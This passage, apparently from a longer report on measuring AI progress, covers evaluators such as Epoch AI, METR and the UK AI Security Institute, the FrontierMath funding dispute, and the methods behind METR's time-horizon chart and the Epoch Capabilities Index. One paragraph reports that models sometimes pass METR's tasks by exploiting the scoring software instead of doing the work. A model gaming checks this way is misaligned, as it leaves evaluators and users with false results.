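No single institution does the equivalent job for AI. The table lists the best-known groups by the year they started.

| Organisation | Started | What it measures | Who pays | What it needs from developers | Are the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Researchers' forecasts, hardware prices, past technology trends | Philanthropic grants | Nothing | Yes |
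| AI Index, Stanford | 2017 | Yearly collection of data on research, investment, performance and policy | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Very little | Yes |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Training compute, chips, data centres, benchmark scores | Mostly philanthropic grants, plus commissioned work | Nothing for compute estimates, model access for benchmarks | Database yes, most FrontierMath problems no |
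| METR | 2022, independent since 2023 | Length of task that AI can complete, and dangerous capabilities | Donations | Model access, sometimes before release | Results yes, most tasks no |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | British government | Model access, often before release | Reports yes, most tests no |
| ARC Prize | 2024 | Scores on puzzles that people find easy | Donations | Model access | Practice puzzles yes, test puzzles no |

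The groups that need nothing from developers measure what goes into AI or what experts think of it. Groups that measure what models can do must be able to run them. They can usually buy access to a released model, but they need the developer's invitation to test an unreleased one. They also keep most of their tests secret, because a developer could train a model on published ones. This protects the scores, but outsiders have to trust the testers about what the tests contain.

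Philanthropy pays for much of this work. One of the most important funders is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has supported both AI Impacts and Epoch AI. Epoch also sells custom research and advisory services, and its public dashboard describes the organisation as "trusted by leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind, and governments worldwide". This paid work may raise questions about Epoch's independence, as it would for a climate laboratory that advised oil companies, but Epoch's customers are also among the few people who can tell it when its estimates are wrong.

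### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute about independence is over FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished. The best models at the time solved under 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around that day, Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

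In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until about the time of the o3 announcement, and that it had been a mistake not to negotiate harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and all their solutions except those to a reserved set of 50. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and had supported keeping the reserved set.

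Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch's later conduct also counts in its favour. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure its sponsor had advertised. Epoch suggested that OpenAI's internal test had used more computation or a different version of the problem set, and OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize found a similar gap on its own puzzles, where the December version had scored 75.7% and the released model scored no more than 53% in the settings ARC Prize could test.

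So Epoch didn't skew its results to please OpenAI, but OpenAI could still study problems and solutions that its competitors couldn't see. Even without training on them, it could use them to judge which of its methods worked. Readers comparing companies' scores in December 2024 had no way to know about this access. BP's support for Scripps was different because it gave BP no advantage in what was being measured.

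### METR's access and the movement of staff

METR, which charts the length of tasks AI can complete, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and credits for running them. Its largest announced gift, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

Access is harder to do without. Companies decide whether METR sees a model before release, for how long, and whether it can read the model's reasoning, and they can set conditions on what METR publishes. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR said none of its earlier reports had needed such approval. It argues that tests run shortly before release are not enough, and that outsiders should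 also be able to check a developer's internal results.

This arrangement puts pressure on METR even if nobody at OpenAI asks for a more favorable report, since a company can decline to invite METR back. The pressure is weaker for METR's chart, because METR can test most models once they are on sale. It is strongest for unreleased models, where early warning would be most useful.

People also move between the evaluators and the companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. So had Paul Christiano, who started the research centre that METR grew out of and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Moves in the other direction cause more suspicion. In 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that builds training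 environments for AI and aims to automate all work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic the same year.

Evaluators defend hiring from AI companies by pointing out, correctly, that few other people know how to test these models. A former OpenAI researcher may also be better at spotting a misleading OpenAI claim. The founders of Mechanize argued that automation would make people far richer, and saw no betrayal in working towards it. But Epoch's donors funded trend data partly because they were concerned about AI risk, and some of the expertise they funded is now helping to speed up the trend. In carbon dioxide monitoring, the staffing problem is that few graduate students want to spend years on calibration.

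### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments do this work themselves. They argued that ordinary rule-making was too slow for AI, and that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This capacity could help officials direct AI development and use towards social and economic benefits, and give them early warning of dangerous new capabilities or harmful systems already in use. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects.

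As a company founder, Clark had an interest in the outcome, and he also helped lead Stanford's AI Index for several years. But government measurement would have reduced his company's control over what the public knew about its models, so the proposal is hard to see as self-serving.

Some governments now have institutes that test AI models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with an initial commitment of £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. That initial sum would fund the Scripps programme, which maintains the Keeling curve, for more than a century at $700,000 a year. By the end of 2025, when it published its first report on trends, the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its US counterpart signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.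 By then, nine national governments and the EU had begun running joint tests through an international network.

The British and American institutes depend mainly on voluntary agreements for access, so their position is closer to METR's than to NOAA's. The EU's AI office has legal power to demand documents and to evaluate models itself. None of the three publishes a regular series, with named models and a stable method, that the public could follow as it follows the Mauna Loa readings. Such a series would come closest to what Whittlestone and Clark wanted, but developers might object that it would reveal weaknesses in their products.

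### Duplicates, standards and security

AI has less duplicate measurement than the number of organisations suggests. The AI Index takes its figures for training compute from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Duplicate measurement works better for capabilities, as the two retests of o3 showed. The British institute also measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, which gives a partial check on METR.

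Common standards are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and other evaluators have adopted it. Shared software helps two groups run a test the same way, but there is no equivalent of a calibration tank with a known amount of carbon dioxide, because nobody has a model with a known amount of ability. METR's nearest substitute is the time skilled people take to do the same tasks, which is a much less consistent reference than a tank of gas.

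The AI groups' records are also short. Epoch's compute data go back to the 1950s, but only because researchers reconstructed the early values from old papers. Both systems depend on a few funders, who can change their minds within a year. The House committee's 2027 bill would reduce funding for both, since its 31% cut also covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US government's AI testers.

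A gap in either record can be permanent. Evaluators can't rerun a closed model after its developer withdraws it, just as scientists can't now sample the air of spring 1964. Only models with published weights stay available for anyone to test again.

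## METR's time-horizon chart, 2025 to 2026

METR first published its time-horizon chart in March 2025. The chart is one of the two series that Steinhardt suggested as AI's counterpart to the Keeling curve. Each point shows the length of task that one model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, and the figure doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for two hours.

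### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and has four steps.

1. *Collect tasks.* The first set had 170, nearly all in software. Of these, 66 take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 range from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In a 56-minute task, the person or model writes a program that converts data from one format to another. In an eight-hour one, they make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. Software scores every task automatically.
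2. *Time skilled people.* METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such times, METR's researchers estimated the length.
3. *Run the models.* Each model tries each task about eight times, with tools that let it act on a computer. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, the pass mark is roughly what a person achieves.
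4. *Fit a curve.* METR assumes that the model's chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model tries 20 tasks at each of four lengths. It completes 17 of the 15-minute tasks, 13 of the one-hour tasks, 7 of the four-hour tasks and 3 of the 16-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at two hours, halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours, although no task in the set takes two hours. The same curve crosses 80% at about 23 minutes. METR's real curves are about as shallow as this one, and Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

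### The first trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from April 2025. On a logarithmic axis, the horizons lay close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

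The interval for any one model was much wider, but Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than the individual points. If METR happened to choose tasks of a given length that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the line without making it steeper. They also noted that o3 lay above the line, which suggested faster growth since 2024, but only seven frontier models had come out in that time.

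In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks, dropped some flawed tasks and ran on Inspect, the British institute's testing software. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on its chart. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn them, they needed different tools, or they had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new values fell within the old intervals, but some still changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

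The revision hardly changed the doubling time since 2019, which was 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, or about 17-fold. The choice of models makes a big difference over so short a period, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put recent growth nearer tenfold a year. It attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicted slower growth once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

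METR then found a mistake in how its curve-fitting used regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are thin. METR (2026) reported in March that the correction had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month's progress if horizons double every 89 days.

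The table shows the best models across these changes. The values for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), who took them from METR's corrected chart.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
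| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes (first version of the method) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (on the chart since May) | At least 16 hours |

### Why the chart reached its limit

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails often enough on the longest tasks. By 2026 the best models no longer failed often enough. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

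A second invented model shows the effect. Given the same 80 tasks, it completes 19 of the 20 tasks at 15 minutes, 18 at one hour, 16 at four hours and 13 at 16 hours. Its success rate never drops to 50%, so its horizon of about 48 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the longest task. If it had completed two fewer of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon would be about 24 hours, and with two more it would be about 165. The estimate depends almost entirely on those 20 tasks, and METR had far fewer than 20 of that length.

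This is roughly what happened to Claude Opus 4.6. Lee points out that its estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which did much to make progress seem to be accelerating. But its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper bound. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, a 13-fold interval covers about 11 months of progress. David Rein of METR has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

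On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that the chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. A single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and several well-known models released that spring had no time-horizon estimate.

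Adding long tasks is slow because someone has to time people on them. Three people each spending a working month (167 hours) on one task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of the human time in the original study. Half of such attempts might fail, as about half did on the original tasks of a minute or more.

Cheating, in which a model sometimes earns a passing score by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the work, made the problem worse. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review each suspect run. Cheating mattered little when it was rare. But in June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. Presumably the lowest estimate counts cheating runs as failures, the middle one excludes them, and the highest counts them as successes. METR considered none of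 the three robust.

Each way of counting is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the run as a failure could understate its ability. The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 24, which is over two and a half years of progress at the original seven-month doubling time.

### What METR has published since September 2026

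METR has since looked for other evidence. On 5 November it released a partly redacted report on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This measure combines scores from many tests and doesn't use time horizons. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

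On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time-horizon work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

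The difference may come from training. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Most of METR's earlier tasks could be checked by software, so the old chart measured the abilities that developers were best at improving.

Newsroom America describes the new long tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR is relying more on estimates and less on timed attempts, the chart can cover longer tasks, but its unit becomes less trustworthy, because it is hard to check whether a task that a researcher estimates at 200 hours would take 100 or 400.

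METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note of 30 November, instead compares how quickly people work with different models. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison doesn't require knowing how long the task takes without AI, so it could still work for models that are too capable for METR's tasks to measure. But this was a pilot with one task, and it measures how much a model helps a person, not what the model can do alone.

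### Unrealistic tasks

The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and doubts that the chart shows anything substantial about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: software can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few limit the resources a model can use, and few penalize mistakes.

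METR concedes most of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, and they saw no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, with weaker data. METR found exponential growth there too, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

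So METR mainly defends the slope. But if AI improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones and started well behind, it would reach any given length of messy task a fixed number of months later, and the chart would still be a useful guide to the pace. It is unclear whether AI does improve equally fast on both, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI, he finds much shorter horizons than METR's chart would suggest. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend imply. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is evidence from real work, whereas METR's messiness test used only tasks from its own set.

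### Who METR timed

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Of the 800 attempts, 249 were at tasks of half a minute or less. On the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, so METR had three or four completion times for each task it timed.

METR replies that the people were skilled professionals and that it has always described them as newcomers to each problem, like a new employee or a freelancer. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the models' results fitted the contractors' times. Measured against the maintainers, a two-hour horizon would therefore shrink to between 7 and 24 minutes. That is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace experienced staff.

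*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the horizons depend on the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. A consistent error in task length as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. In every version, though, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

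That supports METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual points on it. One gap remains, which ErnestScribbler also notes. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate recent horizons and the speed of growth. Only METR has the data to check whether it did this.

### Time as a measure of difficulty

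In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks and technical paper but thought the premise was flawed. He objected to measuring how hard a problem is for a machine by how long a person needs to solve it. A program can do in a second a calculation that would take a person a day, and people easily do some things that AI fails at.

Kwa and colleagues found that models fail more often on longer tasks. The logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly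 as METR assumed. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Most of the progress from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) falls in the flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates the improvement from 2023 to 2024 compared with what came after. The recent speed-up happened where the scale is steeper, so the finding doesn't undermine it, but the straight line over the whole period now looks partly accidental. Some critics go further and regard time horizons as an ordinary test score on a stretched scale.

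### The 50% success bar

Marcus also questioned the choice of 50%, since few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR answers that it also publishes 80% horizons, which grow at about the same rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. If one task in 50 had a broken scoring program, no model could reach 99%.

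A model can also meet the 50% bar without having an even chance on each task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could rely on the model for the first third if they could identify those tasks in advance, but METR hasn't shown that anyone can.

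### Why the public cites this chart

Kevin Roose's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that no other data on AI progress has caught the public's attention like the chart from METR, an organisation of about 30 people. One likely reason is that the chart's unit is working time, and an afternoon's work is easier to picture than 10²⁶ FLOP. METR also measures ability directly, whereas inferring ability from a compute chart requires a scaling law and some link from loss to ability.

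The chart also covers six years of models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this was unusual because models reach the top of most benchmarks soon after the benchmarks are introduced, and scores on the harder replacements can't be compared with the old ones. METR rated every task by how long it takes humans, so it could put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same chart. It can also test closed models, whose developers often no longer disclose training compute.

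According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and one of METR's authors has defended its central findings against the methodological criticism. But the chart's simple unit also makes it easy to misread. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months, which treats a doubling of task length as a doubling of ability.

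### How it compares with the carbon dioxide record

METR's chart comes closest to matching the Mauna Loa record on independence, one of the five features that made that record strong evidence. METR runs the tests itself, though companies control its access to unreleased models.

The chart also uses a single unit, which most measures of AI ability lack. But an hour of human work depends on which human and which work, and METR had to choose both. A gas analyser that gave readings 5 to 18 times higher for one group of technicians than for another would be useless for the Keeling curve, which rises by half a per cent a year. METR's chart is useful despite errors of that size only because the time horizon has grown so fast.

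Task length seems more closely related to harm than FLOP does, since a model that can carry out a month-long project unaided could do more damage than one that can't. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out catastrophic harm from a model with a one-month horizon, but neither they nor anyone else has supplied a formula for the risk at a given length. Publishing the chart may also help lengthen the time horizons it tracks, by influencing the investors and companies that follow it.

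METR has used the method for less than two years, and in that time it has changed its tasks twice and corrected its curve-fitting once. Keeling's group could link its new measurements to the old ones because it had kept its old tanks. METR has also kept its old tasks, but in January 2026 it could re-estimate the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, so the early part of the line still depends on the first version of the test.

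## Why AI progress has no single measured quantity

Training compute is measured in FLOP and METR's time horizons in hours. Most other evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks, and a benchmark score is only the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solved. Researchers have to add assumptions to estimate from these scores how capable models are or how fast they are improving, and the estimates depend heavily on which assumptions they choose.

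### The short life of a benchmark

Since about 2018, researchers have plotted benchmark scores against time. Scores typically stay low while a test is too hard for the models, rise steeply, and then flatten near the maximum. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to "saturate", or reach this plateau, within one to three years. The table shows three examples.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score near launch | Later score |
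|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| SWE-bench Verified, real faults in open-source software | August 2024 | About 33% | About 80% (late 2025) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The scores near the top are also the least reliable. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a score in the 80s was probably close to the most a model could get through good programming alone. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped recommending the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of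 FrontierMath's problems, and the GPT-6 Astra score comes from the corrected set.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start again near zero. The best model of July 2025 scored about 5% on Tier 4, but it was far better at mathematics than GPT-4, which scored 86% on MMLU. Each test has its own scale and covers a limited range of ability. To link two tests, researchers need models that score well above zero on the new one and well below 100% on the old one, and often there are few of these.

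Longer-lasting tests are possible but less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models, but only over a narrow range of ability. Questions that range from easy to very hard cover more models, but few of them suit any one model, so the results are noisy.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

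Statisticians classify scales by which comparisons they support, and temperature has examples of each kind.

- An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. "Cold", "mild" and "hot" are in order, but nobody can say whether the step from cold to mild equals the step from mild to hot.
- An *interval* scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is just the freezing point of water.
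- A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, 10 °C is 283 kelvin and 20 °C is 293, so the second is about 3.5% higher.

Carbon dioxide concentration in ppm is on a ratio scale, and climate science relies on that. The formula for eventual warming divides the current concentration by the baseline concentration, and the result would be meaningless if the zero were arbitrary.

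*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applied the same classification to AI. Training time, energy use and parameter counts are on ratio scales. A leaderboard is ordinal, because it shows that one model beat another but not by how much. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score, whose zero would be arbitrary.

Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up needs at least an interval scale. Suppose each year's best model beats the previous year's. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 10 both fit that order, but progress is steady with the first set and accelerating with the second.

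It can be hard even to rank AI systems by capability. Perrier points out that a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, so there may be no universal ranking, and a single scale for capability might not exist.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most ambitious attempt at such a scale. It is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind paid for and two of its researchers co-wrote. It adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The core formula is

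score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

An invented example with α = 1 for both benchmarks shows how the formula links models that never took the same test:

1. Set the difficulty of an easy benchmark at 0. Model X scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0.
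2. Model Y scores 82% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1.5.
3. Y also takes a hard benchmark and scores 18%. That puts Y 1.5 below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3.
4. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 82%, so its capability is 4.5.

Models X and Z have no test in common, but they can be compared through model Y, which shares a test with each. A computer estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer results.

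The formula fixes neither the zero nor the size of a unit. For example, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would change no predicted score. Epoch AI therefore defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 150 °C is not 15% hotter than 130 °C. Epoch AI fits all capabilities and difficulties together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others.

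Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The estimate uses data from 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the current rate.

### What the intervals depend on

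Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. With α = 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each equal one unit of capability.

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, have also used an S-curve based on the normal distribution. It looks almost the same on a chart, and it would be hard to tell from benchmark scores which curve is right. On that curve, the step from 88% to 95% is a fifth smaller than the step from 50% to 73%. Human IQ scores have the same weakness because test designers fit them to a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

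The broad trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would look much the same on any reasonable curve, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. A harder problem is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scale would be ordinal, because the data would determine only the order of the models.

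*Messier* (2026) partially checks the ECI, using results on individual tasks and a simpler formula without the slope α. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, and the agreement was about as close for programming alone and for mathematics alone. This supports the ECI's order well, but a rank correlation ignores the distances between models, so it can't show whether the ECI's intervals are right.

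Ho and colleagues also had to assume that one number can describe a model, which they say is "of course not the case". The index is still useful, since its predictions explained about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The index also depends on which benchmarks were chosen and, in effect, how they were weighted. The chosen benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one into two similar halves would double its influence.

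### The same progress on two charts

The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons have risen steeply. The table shows four models on both scales, using Epoch AI's scores and METR's corrected horizons.

| Model | Released | ECI | Gain | 50% time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
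| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 12 hours | 9 hours |

On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to o1 is more than three times as large as the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, but measured in hours, the later step is 15 times as large as the earlier one.

The two charts have different shapes mostly because their vertical axes use different scales. METR's formula for the chance of success is the ECI formula with the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that ECI capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds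 to roughly 5 ECI points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is nearly three doublings, or about sevenfold growth.

The share of tasks that a model completes can also rise steadily while its time horizon grows exponentially. The tasks in METR's first set ranged in length from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, each doubling of the time horizon would add about 6 percentage points to a model's score, and METR's results come close to this. A model that goes from solving 60% of the tasks to solving 66% has therefore roughly doubled its time horizon.

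Critics of the time-horizon chart argue that its exponential shape may come more from how human task times grow than from how AI improves. The time a person needs rises roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them, and a less able person typically takes some multiple of an expert's time, as METR's contractors did on code they hadn't seen before. If so, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential gains in hours. The critics add that if capability instead rose in proportion to hours, the six months after GPT-5 would have added three times as much capability as the whole earlier history of computing.

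Hours are a reasonable unit for economic questions, such as whether to hire an AI system, because people sell their work by the hour. But they don't measure ability. A programmer who finishes a job in a tenth of the time is worth much more to an employer, though few people would call her ten times as intelligent.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The choice of scale matters most for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The doubling time of METR's time horizon is also shorter for models released since 2024.

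The critics suggest that newer benchmarks caused some or all of the change. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at the same time. These benchmarks are also steeper, so a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

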